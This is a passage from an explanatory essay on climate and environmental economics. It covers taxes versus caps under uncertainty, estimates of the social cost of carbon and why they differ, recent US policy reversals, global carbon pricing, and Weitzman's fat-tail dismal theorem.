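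A regulator who doesn't know where the threshold is has much less reason to prefer a cap. Suppose emissions will cause a $10,000 loss once they reach a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes. Each additional tonne has a 1% chance of triggering the loss, so expected marginal damage is a flat $100 and a price is better. If the regulator can narrow the threshold down to between 20 and 24 tonnes, each tonne in that range does $2,500 of expected harm and the case for a cap is strong again. The case for a cap therefore depends on knowing fairly well how much of the activity would cause a disaster, not just on knowing that a disaster is possible.

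### Harm that builds up

With a stock pollutant such as carbon dioxide, unexpected emissions this year also add to the damage in later years, which gives a regulator more reason to control the quantity. Hoel and Karp (2001) calculate how much this strengthens the case for quantity controls in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*.

Let b now be the slope of each year's marginal damage as the accumulated stock grows, s the share of the stock that remains after a year, and β the present value of a dollar due in a year. If the regulator sets policy for each year in advance, and cost shocks in different years are unrelated, a tax is better when

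b/c < (1 − βs²)/β

If the pollutant disappears within the year, s is 0 and the right-hand side is about 1, which is Weitzman's condition apart from a year's discounting. If it never disappears, the right-hand side equals the discount rate, so at a 3 percent rate a tax is better only if the damage slope is less than 3 percent of the cost slope. If 1 percent of the stock decays each year, that limit rises to about 5 percent.

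The choice also depends on how long each decision lasts. If firms and the regulator could adjust only every five years, the 3 percent limit for a permanent pollutant would fall to about 0.6 percent, because errors would add more to the stock before anyone could correct them. Hoel and Karp show that taxes are always better when the periods are short enough.

Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, added cost shocks that persist from one year to the next. Under a tax, several years of high costs would produce several years of high emissions, which would build up in the atmosphere. Persistent shocks therefore favour a cap, as do slow decay of the pollutant, a low discount rate and damages that grow over time.

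Even so, both papers concluded that a tax is better for greenhouse gases. One year's emissions are small compared with the stock already in the atmosphere, so the damage from a tonne is almost the same whether the year's total is high or low. Karp and Traeger put the ratio of the slopes for carbon dioxide at about 0.005 percent, nearly 300 times smaller than a 1.5 percent discount rate. Newell and Pizer found that the advantage of a tax over a cap was almost five times the entire gain from a cap.

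They also found that people can reach the same conclusion without agreeing on the damage. A damage curve steep enough to justify a cap would also justify very deep cuts in emissions. In their climate example, any such curve would make the best level of emissions zero. More generally, they found that a price is better when the best cut in emissions is below about 40 percent, unless the existing stock is small or benefits and costs diverge quickly. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, capped quantities but required a cut of only about 5 percent of forecast global emissions. They considered that combination inconsistent under any belief about climate damage.

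Karp later joined Traeger in questioning the consensus he had helped to build. They accept that the damage curve is very flat, but argue that φ is not zero for a stock harm. Suppose engineers find an unexpectedly cheap way to make clean steel. Abatement costs fall now and stay low, so people will emit less in future. The stock will then be smaller than the regulator had expected, so the discovery lowers the marginal damage from a tonne released today as well as the marginal cost of abatement.

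This makes the best quantity change less in response to the news. In the factory example, if both curves fall by $10, the best quantity remains 20 tonnes, so the cap is exactly right, while the tax cuts emissions to 15 tonnes. Even when the damage curve is nearly flat (b close to zero), a cap is still better than a tax if φ is above one half.

Slow adoption makes φ larger. If only a few firms use the new method at first, today's abatement cost falls a little while future emissions fall a lot. Karp and Traeger estimated from data on patents and emissions that firms adopt about 30 percent of an innovation within five years, and they assumed that governments revise policy every five years. With their baseline numbers and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, a cap is better if firms adopt less than 30 percent within five years, so the two instruments perform about equally well at the estimated speed.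 That threshold rises to 53 percent if the climate responds more strongly to emissions, and to 80 percent if damage rises more steeply with warming. If both are true, or if the discount rate is 0.5 percent, a cap is better at any speed of adoption.

Karp and Traeger's argument, which concerns lasting surprises in technology, weakens the case for a carbon tax but doesn't reverse it. A cold winter or a recession changes this year's costs but has little effect on emissions a decade later, so φ for such shocks is close to zero. Karp and Traeger leave these shocks out because, they argue, governments can tie climate policy to published economic figures. Where governments don't, temporary shocks still matter to the choice of instrument and favor a tax. Karp and Traeger also say that a cap is not necessarily the better instrument for carbon dioxide.

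### Permits with a floor and a ceiling

According to Kaplow and Shavell, Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a mixture of a tax and a quantity limit is better than either alone. One such mixture is a cap with a floor and a ceiling on the permit price. If the price reaches the ceiling, the government sells as many extra permits as firms want at that price. If it falls to the floor, the government buys permits back or withholds them from sale.

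In the b = 6 example, a plain cap of 20 tonnes lets the permit price rise to $130 or fall to $110. Suppose the government adds a ceiling of $127.50 and a floor of $112.50. When costs are high, firms buy extra permits at the ceiling and emit 21.25 tonnes. When costs are low, the government takes permits off the market until emissions are 18.75 tonnes. Those are the ideal amounts, so the loss disappears. With many possible costs instead of two, a floor and ceiling would only come close to the ideal amounts.

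Setting the floor and the ceiling at the same price turns the scheme into a tax, and moving them far apart turns it into an ordinary cap. Where marginal damage is flatter, the best floor and ceiling are closer together. In the b = 1 example, the floor would be $116.67 and the ceiling $123.33.

William Pizer found in 2002 that a price ceiling alone, which he called a safety valve, would greatly reduce the expected cost of capping carbon emissions. The factory example suggests why. If the government tightens the cap to 18.75 tonnes and keeps the $127.50 ceiling, firms emit 18.75 tonnes when costs are low and pay the ceiling price to emit up to 21.25 when costs are high, so no floor is needed. But a ceiling removes the certainty about emissions that made a cap attractive near a threshold. If the fish died at 21 tonnes, firms would emit enough to kill them whenever costs were high.

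Other proposals let the cap respond more gradually. Karp and Traeger (2021), in *Smart Cap*, describe a cap that adjusts to the market price of permits and so uses what firms know about their costs. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Quantities with Prices*, want to combine prices and quantities instead of choosing between them. Stavins (2020, *Environmental and Energy Policy and the Economy*) argues that the details of a carbon tax or a permit scheme can matter more than which of the two a government picks.

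### A tax that rises with the quantity

Kaplow and Shavell think economists drew the wrong lesson from the 1974 comparison. The cap was better in the b = 6 example only because the regulator had to charge $120 for every tonne, although the harm from each tonne rises with the total. They would instead charge each tonne its own marginal damage, which is $6 for the first tonne, $60 for the tenth and 6q dollars for the q-th. The factory would stop where its abatement cost equals that charge, so it would emit the ideal amount whether its costs are high (21.25 tonnes) or low (18.75 tonnes).

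The regulator can announce this schedule without knowing abatement costs, but would have to estimate them to choose the best single tax or the best cap. A cap is a crude schedule that charges nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount beyond it, so the best schedule is never worse than the best cap. If the damage is uncertain, Kaplow and Shavell would use the expected damage at each quantity, and they prove that no other schedule does better on average when cost and damage are unrelated.

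Weitzman acknowledged that there was no good theoretical reason to leave such schedules out. He compared a single price with a single quantity because both are familiar and easy to understand. Kaplow and Shavell answer that people already cope with income taxes whose rates rise with income, and can look up what they owe in a table.

Their solution is harder to apply when many firms contribute to the same harm, because the right rate for each firm depends on how much the others emit. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the government could announce the rate at the end of each period, once it knows the total, and that firms would soon learn to predict it. Alternatively, the government could issue numbered permits with rising usage fees. In the b = 6 example, the first permit would carry a fee of $6 and the tenth a fee of $60. Firms would trade the permits until the last one in use was worth only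 its fee, which would bring emissions to the right total without anyone having to forecast it.

A simpler possibility is to charge everyone the same rate and revise it. If the factory emits 25 tonnes at a tax of $120, a regulator who knows that c is 2 can work out that costs are high and change the tax to $127.50. Resetting the tax to the latest marginal damage worked for the smoky factory, but here the swings would grow because marginal damage is steeper than marginal abatement cost, which is also the condition under which a cap beats a fixed tax. Revising the rate therefore answers Weitzman only if the regulator moves in small steps or learns enough about costs to calculate the new rate. If there are few firms, they may also change their emissions to influence the next rate.

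Both remedies depend on knowing the damage curve, but a rising schedule requires knowing more of it than a cap does. Suppose the regulator knows that the twentieth tonne does $120 of harm but thinks marginal damage rises by $1 a tonne, when it actually rises by $6. A schedule based on that belief leads the factory to emit 23.3 or 16.7 tonnes, with an average loss of $17.36. A cap of 20 tonnes would lose only $6.25, because it relies only on the harm from the twentieth tonne, which the regulator has right.

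William Baumol and Wallace Oates generally recommended choosing a target quantity because the harm at different levels of pollution is hard to measure. Kaplow and Shavell object that Baumol and Oates never considered a tax equal to expected damage. A regulator who thought the damage curve equally likely to have a slope of $1 or $6 could base a tax schedule on the average slope, $3.50, and that schedule would do better than any cap when averaged over the two possibilities. This works only if the regulator can assign a probability to each possible damage curve and the average of those curves is finite.

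The argument also assumes that firms' private knowledge is about their costs. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study developers who have private beliefs about how much harm their systems will do, and find that a Pigouvian tax no longer leads to the best outcome.

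## How have governments put a price on carbon damage, and why do the figures differ so widely?

Setting a tax at expected damage requires an estimate of that damage, and governments have probably worked harder to estimate it for carbon dioxide than for any other source of harm. US federal agencies began putting a dollar value on carbon emissions in 2008. In 2021 their usual figure was $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated $190, and in May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop using any figure. Academic estimates from the same few years range from about $50 to more than $1,200.

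### From one tonne to a price

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by running a model of the climate and the economy twice, adding a small pulse of carbon dioxide in one year of the second run. They project population, income and emissions, calculate how much the pulse raises the temperature in each later year, estimate the harm from that warming in money, and discount the yearly losses to a present value. They then divide the total by the size of the pulse to get the cost per tonne.

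A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly half a degree Celsius, so one tonne warms it by half a trillionth of a degree, and most of that warming lasts for centuries. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and loses 1% of that for each further degree. Each degree then costs $1 trillion a year, and each tonne 50 cents. If the loss grows with the economy at 1.5% a year and never ends, its present value is $0.50/(r − 1.5%), where r is the discount rate.

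| Discount rate | Cost of the tonne | Share from harm more than a century away |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | 61% |
| 2.5% | $50 | 38% |
| 3% | $33 | 23% |
| 5% | $14 | 3% |
| 7% | $9 | 0.5% |

The physical harm from a tonne of emissions is the same in every row. At a 2% discount rate, most of the cost comes from harm to people who will live more than a century from now, while at 7%, harm in the next sixty years accounts for 96% of it.

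Full-scale models are a little less sensitive to the discount rate, partly because they leave out damages after some date, often 2300. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) changed only the near-term discount rate in their model. The price was $80 at 3%, $118 at 2.5%, $185 at 2% and $308 at 1.5%.

The figure also depends on the year of emission. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a central figure of $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, $230 for 2030 and $310 for 2050. The figure rises because a later tonne adds heat to a world that is already hotter, and because people will be richer by then and will pay more to avoid the damage.

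### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known argument about the discount rate followed a review that Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, led for the British Treasury in 2006. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions straight away. Nordhaus, using his DICE model, had long recommended a low carbon price that rises gradually. Most of the gap came from two numbers in the Ramsey rule, the standard formula for a social discount rate:

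r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is relative risk aversion, which also measures how much less a dollar is worth to richer people. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the rate at which society discounts people's welfare merely because it comes later.

| | Stern | Nordhaus, DICE-2007 |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Discount rate if g is 1.5% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
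| Cost of the 50-cent tonne, counting 280 years | $120 | $17 |
| Cost of the 50-cent tonne, counting forever | $500 | $17 |
| Their own price per tonne of carbon dioxide | about $85 | about $8 |

Stern's price assumes that emissions grow unchecked. He chose his δ on ethical grounds. In his view, a person's welfare should not count for less because they are born later, and the only reason to discount it is that they may never exist. The EPA notes that a δ of 0.1% corresponds to a 91% chance that humanity survives the next hundred years.

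Nordhaus thought the rate should match the returns that people actually require on their savings. If ordinary investments earn 4.5%, a government that spends money on emission cuts yielding 1.6% leaves future generations poorer than it could have. That argument has a gap, since nobody has promised to make the alternative investments and hand the proceeds to the people whom the warming harms. But Nordhaus also attacked Stern's parameters directly, with examples of the following kind. Suppose a flaw in the climate will cost people 0.1% of their consumption every year, starting two centuries from now and continuing forever. With η at 1, the growth of the economy cancels out of the calculation, because the loss grows as fast as the value of a dollar falls. Only δ is left to shrink it. At Stern's 0.1%, people today should give up 56% of a year's consumption to fix the flaw, although their descendants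 will be many times richer. At 1.5% they should give up about 0.3%. (The word "forever" does a good deal of the work here. If the losses stopped after three centuries, Stern's 56% would be 19%.)

Later economists have mostly settled nearer to Stern's rate. In a survey of experts by Drupp and colleagues, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) summarises, the median social discount rate was 2%. Part of the shift comes from Nordhaus's own method of matching the discount rate to market interest rates, which fell over several decades. When Rennert and colleagues fitted their parameters to interest rates and growth, they got a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24, which gives a discount rate of about 2.1% with growth of 1.5%.

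Nordhaus's own figures have also risen. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), which uses DICE-2023, puts the price at $66 per tonne if current policies continue and $50 on the path that best balances costs and benefits. The second figure, which is the Pigouvian price in the strict sense, is lower because there is less warming on that path, so one more tonne does less harm.

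### The official figures and their successors

The $51 figure of 2021 came from a method that a working group of US agencies developed in 2010. The group averaged the results of DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, at constant discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. It added a fourth value, the 95th percentile at 3%, to represent small chances of very large harm. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017, the same year that a National Academies panel recommended rebuilding the calculation from the bottom up. President Biden revived the group in 2021, and as a stopgap it reissued its old numbers adjusted for inflation, including $51 for the average at 3%.

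Rennert and colleagues then did most of the rebuilding with a new model, GIVE. They ran it 10,000 times, each time drawing different values for population, growth, emissions, the climate's response and the damage. The average was $185, and 90% of the runs fell between $44 and $413. The model counts harm in only four areas: deaths from heat and cold ($90 of the $185), farming ($84), energy use (about $9) and coastal flooding ($2). The farming figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from a benefit of $23, since carbon dioxide helps some crops grow, to a harm of $263.

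The EPA averaged GIVE's damage estimates with two others, one from detailed regional data and one from a survey of earlier studies. For emissions in 2020, it estimated damages of $120, $190 and $340 at near-term discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%. In the peer review that the EPA (2023) published, the economist Maureen Cropper called the work a "huge advance".

Other economists have pooled published estimates instead of building a new model. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, used 14,152 estimates from 446 papers. His average is around $400 per tonne of carbon. Each tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the average is about $109 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the most common values lie between $20 and $27. About 1% of the estimates are below zero, meaning that emissions do good. When Tol replaced the literature's assumptions about discounting and damage with those from expert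 surveys and other research, the median rose by only about $8.

Frances Moore and colleagues (2024) did something similar with 1,823 estimates from 147 papers and got an average of about $283. They also asked experts about the structure of the models, including whether warming does lasting harm to growth and whether the climate has tipping points. Tol doubts there are enough published estimates to measure the effect of so many separate assumptions. His method is more cautious, but for that reason it can't correct for anything most modellers left out.

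| Estimate | How the researchers made it | Dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interim figure, 2021 | Average of three older models at 3% | 51 | |
| DICE-2023 | One model of the world economy | 50 on the best path | 66 under current policies |
| Tol | 14,152 published estimates | about 109 | most common values 20 to 27 |
| Rennert and colleagues | New model, four kinds of harm | 185 | 44 to 413 |
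| EPA | Average of three damage estimates | 190 | 120 to 340, by discount rate |
| Moore and colleagues | Published estimates adjusted to expert opinion | about 283 | |
| Bilal and Känzig (2024) | Effect of world temperature on world output | over 1,200 | 399 to 2,015 |

(The rows use slightly different base years for prices and emissions, which matters little next to the gaps between them.)

### An estimate six times higher

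Most studies before the one in the last row compared countries with one another. If Kenya has an unusually hot year and Peru doesn't, a researcher can use the difference in their economic growth to help estimate the effect of heat. Such studies find that a permanent extra degree lowers output by 1 to 3%. The method leaves out anything that affects every country in the same year, and in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig argue that much of the damage is shared in this way. Droughts, storms and extreme rain depend more on ocean temperatures and moisture in the air across the globe than on how hot one country is.

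They looked instead at years in which the whole planet was warmer than its trend. Scaling up from smaller deviations, they estimated that an unexpected rise of one degree would leave world output per person 14% lower six years later, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22%. After correcting for the partial fading of the extra warmth over those years, they estimated that a permanent one-degree rise would reduce output by 22% in data from 1960 to 2019 and by 34% in a smaller set of countries with records back to 1860. If the reduction were 20%, the tonne in the worked example would do $10 of harm a year instead of 50 cents.

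A result this large calls for caution. Sixty years of data contain only sixty observations of the world's average annual temperature, so a few warm years that happened to coincide with oil shocks or financial crises could skew the estimate. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and repeated the analysis without El Niño years and volcanic eruptions, with similar results. It is harder to check whether the effects of natural temperature swings can be extrapolated to global warming. Natural swings are small, brief and unexpected, while global warming is large, lasting and widely forecast, which gives people time to adapt. Bilal and Känzig accept that their method captures adaptation imperfectly, and that their figures would be an upper bound if people adapted much more than they have so far.

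They also calculate that the world would now be more than 20% richer without the warming since 1960, and that by 2019 warming had cut the yearly growth rate by a third. They say nobody noticed because the loss built up gradually and was hidden by ordinary economic fluctuations. That is possible, but a single time series is limited evidence for so large a loss.

Bilal and Känzig's estimate has also changed between drafts. They first reported a 12% loss per degree and a price of $1,065. Their November 2024 draft kept the 12% loss but raised the price to $1,367. By January 2026 the loss had risen above 20% but the price had fallen to about $1,200, so other choices in the model must have offset most of the change. The peer-reviewed article appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. Even the bottom of their confidence interval, $399, is twice the EPA's central figure.

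### Where the spread comes from

Rennert and colleagues broke down the difference between their $185 estimate and the $44 that a 2016 version of DICE gives. New projections and a new climate model raised the figure to $59, with a discount rate that still began at 3%. Better damage estimates raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185. In dollars, the discount rate accounts for 74% of the increase. That somewhat overstates its effect, because it was changed last and multiplied damage that the earlier steps had already raised. The three steps multiply the price by about 1.3, 1.4 and 2.3, so in proportional terms discounting accounts for about 58% of the increase.

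Discounting can't account for Bilal and Känzig's higher figure, since their pure rate of time preference is 2%, ten times Rennert and colleagues' 0.2%. When they used the effect of local temperature in their own model, the price fell from over $1,200 to $149. The disagreement about damage therefore changes the price by a factor of eight, at least as much as any ordinary disagreement about discounting. The EPA's three damage estimates gave $190, $190 and $200 at a 2% discount rate. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because none of the three uses the kind of evidence that Bilal and Känzig rely on.

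The shape of the damage function matters most at levels of warming nobody has experienced. At 6 degrees of warming, the world would lose half its output under Weitzman's more severe function, but less than a tenth under the usual squared term alone.

Scientists are also unsure of the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They put it between 2.5 and 4 degrees with a probability of about two thirds. Going from the bottom of that range to the top multiplies the price by 1.6 if damage is proportional to warming, and by about 2.6 if damage rises with the square of warming. Bilal and Känzig varied the sensitivity by a factor of two in each direction and got prices from $600 to $2,400.

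Economists also disagree about whether a hot year lowers the level of output or its rate of growth. A lasting 1% loss of output leaves people 1% poorer a century later, while losing a tenth of a percentage point of growth every year leaves them more than 9% poorer, with the gap still widening. Some earlier economists estimated large damages from local temperature by assuming that its effect on growth never fades. Bilal and Känzig assumed only a lasting effect on the level of output, so a permanent effect on growth doesn't explain their high figure.

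Then there is the harm that modellers leave out. The EPA's calculation omits most effects of changing rainfall, most extreme weather, the acidification of the oceans and the chance that the climate passes a tipping point. Leaving something out amounts to pricing it at zero, and the agency says its figures are probably too low for that reason. It also used a risk aversion of roughly 1 to 1.5, although some economists think that people's behaviour towards risk implies something between 2 and 10. (The omitted catastrophes are the subject of Weitzman's dismal theorem, in which the expected loss can be infinite.)

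These sources of spread multiply one another, so a low discount rate raises the price most when the expected damage is already severe. In Tol's data, raising δ by one percentage point lowers the median price by $18 a tonne and the 95th percentile by $90. Adding 1% of world output to the damage from 2.5 degrees of warming raises the median by about $5 and the 95th percentile by $33.

### Do the models give false precision?

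Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks modellers pretend to know things that nobody knows. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he called their models "close to useless" for judging policies. A modeller can choose the discount rate more or less freely, and that choice can change the estimated carbon price several-fold. The damage functions of the time had almost no theory or data behind them. The models also gave no information about catastrophe, which Pindyck considered the main reason to worry about the climate. Readers will trust a price given to the nearest dollar by a large computer model more than they should.

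Modellers reply that officials who approve a power station or a fuel standard put some value on climate harm whether or not they write it down. A model at least makes the assumptions visible, so that a critic can change one and see how the result changes. Modellers have also tried to address Pindyck's criticisms. Rennert and colleagues took their damage estimates from recent research on crops, deaths, energy and coasts, and both they and the EPA report a full distribution of results.

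That answers his criticism fairly well for moderate warming, though damage estimates based on local and global temperature differ by a factor of eight, which suggests that data alone have not settled the damage function either. His criticism still holds for catastrophe, which the new models still mostly leave out.

In a survey published in 2019, Pindyck estimated a carbon price without relying on the models. He asked experts how likely they thought very large economic losses were and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. From their answers, he calculated a price of $200 a tonne or more. When he dropped the outliers and kept only the experts who were confident of their answers, the price fell to $80 to $100. These are average costs over a large cut in emissions, while the figures in the table measure the harm from one more tonne. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable,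 but they are in the same broad range.

### The United States since January 2025

A federal appeals court ruling in 2008 began sixteen years of argument in Washington over which number to use for carbon damage. The court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation for ignoring carbon emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". According to Rennert and colleagues, agencies later used the social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations. Even the first Trump administration kept a figure, although it counted only harm within the United States and discounted future harm at 3% and 7%, which lowered the price to between $1 and $7 a ton.

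On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the working group again and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that some members of Congress doubted that the method followed federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were out of date and too low.

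On 5 May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House regulatory office, issued the instructions to agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. The government would no longer keep a common estimate, and agencies would have to put a money value on greenhouse gases in "few to none" of their decisions. Even where a court requires them to count emissions in tonnes, they should not convert the total into dollars. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported this as the end of the $190 figure.

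Clark's reason was that the uncertainties are too great and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. He listed the discount rate, future growth, population, technology, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Much of this resembles Pindyck's criticism, but Clark reached a different conclusion. An uncertain harm still has an expected value. If an agency counts a rule's costs in dollars but gives no value for the climate harm the rule prevents, it in effect values that harm at zero, which is a more extreme estimate than nearly any in Tol's database.

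In January 2026 the EPA applied the same reasoning to ordinary air pollution. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* reported that the agency had stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by cuts in fine particles and ozone, on the grounds that its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision". A spokeswoman said the agency still takes the health effects into account. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, replied that the agency could publish a range, as it had before.

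The administration has since begun repealing the climate rules themselves. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health, along with the limits on emissions from cars. The agency says this will save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that it will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. The EPA has also repealed its carbon standards for power plants, which the Union of Concerned Scientists condemned in *Cruel Disregard for People's Health*. In late October the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). The EPA had originally published its $190 figure in its analysis of those limits. As of late 2026, the United States has no official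 social cost of carbon and fewer rules in which to use one.

### What emitters actually pay

US agencies used the US figures to judge regulations, not to set a tax, and most American emitters have never paid a carbon price. Many emitters elsewhere do pay one. According to the World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026), 87 carbon taxes and permit schemes cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. The price has doubled in ten years. Coverage has grown faster, from 7% of carbon dioxide emissions in 2010, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*.

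The average price of $21 a tonne is about a ninth of the EPA's $190. If that average counts only emissions covered by a pricing scheme, the average over all emissions, most of which are unpriced, is about $6. The schemes raised $107 billion in 2025, or roughly $7 per covered tonne, which is less than $21 partly because governments give many permits away. Free permits reduce government revenue, but they weaken the incentive to cut emissions much less, since a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it.

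Fuel duties, efficiency standards and subsidies for clean energy also discourage emissions, so the average direct carbon price of $21 understates the total pressure on emitters. Many permit prices result from caps that politicians chose for reasons other than the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. The $21 is therefore neither a rival estimate of that damage nor evidence that governments consider $190 too high, but it is still good evidence that emissions are underpriced. Even Barrage and Nordhaus's $50 is more than twice the average price, so somebody who rejects every higher estimate would still want most of the world's emitters to pay more.

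National self-interest explains some of the shortfall. A country bears the whole cost of its own emission cuts but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Bilal and Känzig use an average cost of $80 a tonne for US climate policies. If a tonne does $149 of harm worldwide, the policies are worth their cost to the world, but less than $80 of that harm falls on the United States, so a government that counted only domestic harm would reject them. If a tonne does $1,200 of harm worldwide, they calculate that the harm to the United States alone exceeds the cost of the policies.

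## Does damage without an upper bound make the right price infinite?

Official carbon prices are averages over thousands of possible futures. Such an average is finite only if the worst futures are unlikely enough relative to the damage they would bring. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that climate change may not meet this condition. Read literally, its dismal theorem implies that the expected loss has no finite value, and a later version makes the social cost of carbon infinite. Some objections to the theorem are much better than others, but even where it holds, a government doesn't need an infinite tax.

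### Averages without a limit

Suppose an accident does at least $1 of damage, and the chance that it does more than x dollars is 1/x^a. Doubling x then divides that chance by 2^a, however large x is. This distribution has a fat tail, whereas under a bell curve each further doubling would cut the chance far more than the last. If a is above 1, the average damage is a/(a − 1), which is $1.50 when a is 3 and $11 when a is 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

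An analyst can always get a finite average by ignoring damage above some limit M. That average is ln M when a is 1 and √M − 1 when a is 0.5.

| a | Ignoring damage above $1,000 | Above $1 million | Above $1 billion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 1.1 | $5.50 | $8.20 | $9.60 | $11 |
| 1 | $6.90 | $13.80 | $20.70 | infinite |
| 0.5 | $31 | $999 | $31,622 | infinite |

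In the top row, the limit barely affects the average. In the bottom row, raising the limit from $1 million to $1 billion multiplies the average by 32, so the choice of limit largely determines the price. When a is 1, damage between $1 and $10 adds $2.30 to the average, and so does damage in each further tenfold range.

Fat tails turn up in ordinary data too. In *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly (2021) describe a bell curve fitted to the damage from American hurricanes. It puts only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, but three of the 71 storms in the data were above that. Past records are also a poor guide when the tail is fat. When a = 1.1, a disaster already known to have done more than $100 billion of damage would do $1.1 trillion on average. Conte and Kelly point out that no loss in a finite world can have an infinite average, so an estimate of one means the data contain few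 or no cases near the true limit.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman asked how much consumption people today would give up so that people about two centuries from now could have one more unit for certain. Let consumption today be 1, and let C be future consumption after climate damage. With the usual formula for the value of an extra dollar, the answer is

E[β/C^η] = E[β × e^(−ηY)]

where β is the weight on the future, η is relative risk aversion, and Y is the logarithm of C, which measures total growth between now and then.

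Suppose η = 2, β = 1, and Y is normally distributed with a mean of 1, so that people in the median future consume 2.7 times as much as today. If the standard deviation of Y is 0.5, a guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth 0.22 units today, because future people will probably be richer. Its value rises to exactly 1 unit at a standard deviation of 1, about 400 units at 2, and about 9 million at 3.

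But nobody knows the standard deviation, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, which Weitzman thought of loosely as the findings of n scientific studies. He assumed that people start by giving each possible standard deviation s a weight proportional to 1/s^k, a form that favours no particular scale, and then update by Bayes' rule. The resulting forecast for Y looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, where the probability of an outcome y falls only as 1/|y|^(n+k).

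With ten observations and k = 1, the power is 11. That would make the tail thin enough in the table above, but not here, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. Going from y = −10 to y = −20 makes an outcome about 2,000 times less likely, but makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times more valuable. As y falls further, the value keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More observations only move the point at which this starts. The theorem also holds if growth follows a distribution with hard limits instead of a bell curve, as long as nobody knows how wide the distribution is. Any utility function will do if relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

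Somebody who lives on $50,000 a year today would have about $2 a year at y = −10 and a hundredth of a cent at y = −20. Nobody can live on either amount, so the infinity comes from futures in which the formula for the value of a dollar no longer applies.

Weitzman knew this, and put a floor under consumption. He linked the floor to a number λ, the equivalent for civilisation of the value of a statistical life for one person. The value of a statistical life is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut, and he put it very roughly at 100 times a year's consumption. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that consumption falls to this floor.

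| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption people would give up to remove the 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The middle row is Weitzman's own example. The floor makes the answer finite but dependent on λ, and he admitted that nobody has much idea what λ is. He made the same complaint about every other way of removing the infinity. An analyst can get a finite number by cutting off the distribution or changing the utility function, but the number depends on the cutoff or function chosen. He thought the only legitimate way to remove the infinity was to have solid prior knowledge that limits the damage.

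His evidence that climate change lacks such a limit was rougher. He used 22 studies of climate sensitivity, allowing for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils, to estimate a chance of about 5% that warming would eventually exceed 10 degrees and about 1% that it would exceed 20. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and they now look too high. The scientists he relied on thought the sensitivity was probably between 2 and 4.5 degrees, and the likely range has since narrowed to 2.5 to 4. But Conte and Kelly found nothing in the later research that contradicts a fat tail, partly because there is almost no evidence on how an economy would fare after 7 degrees of warming.

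### An infinite price for one tonne

The 2009 theorem concerns the value of a sure unit of future consumption, which is not a carbon price because burning less coal cannot guarantee such a unit. Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, instead assumed that cutting one tonne raises future consumption by the same small percentage in every possible future. The cut then adds very little, in absolute terms, to the consumption of people who have almost nothing. Its value is proportional to the average of C^(1−η), so catastrophic futures dominate that average only if η is above 1.

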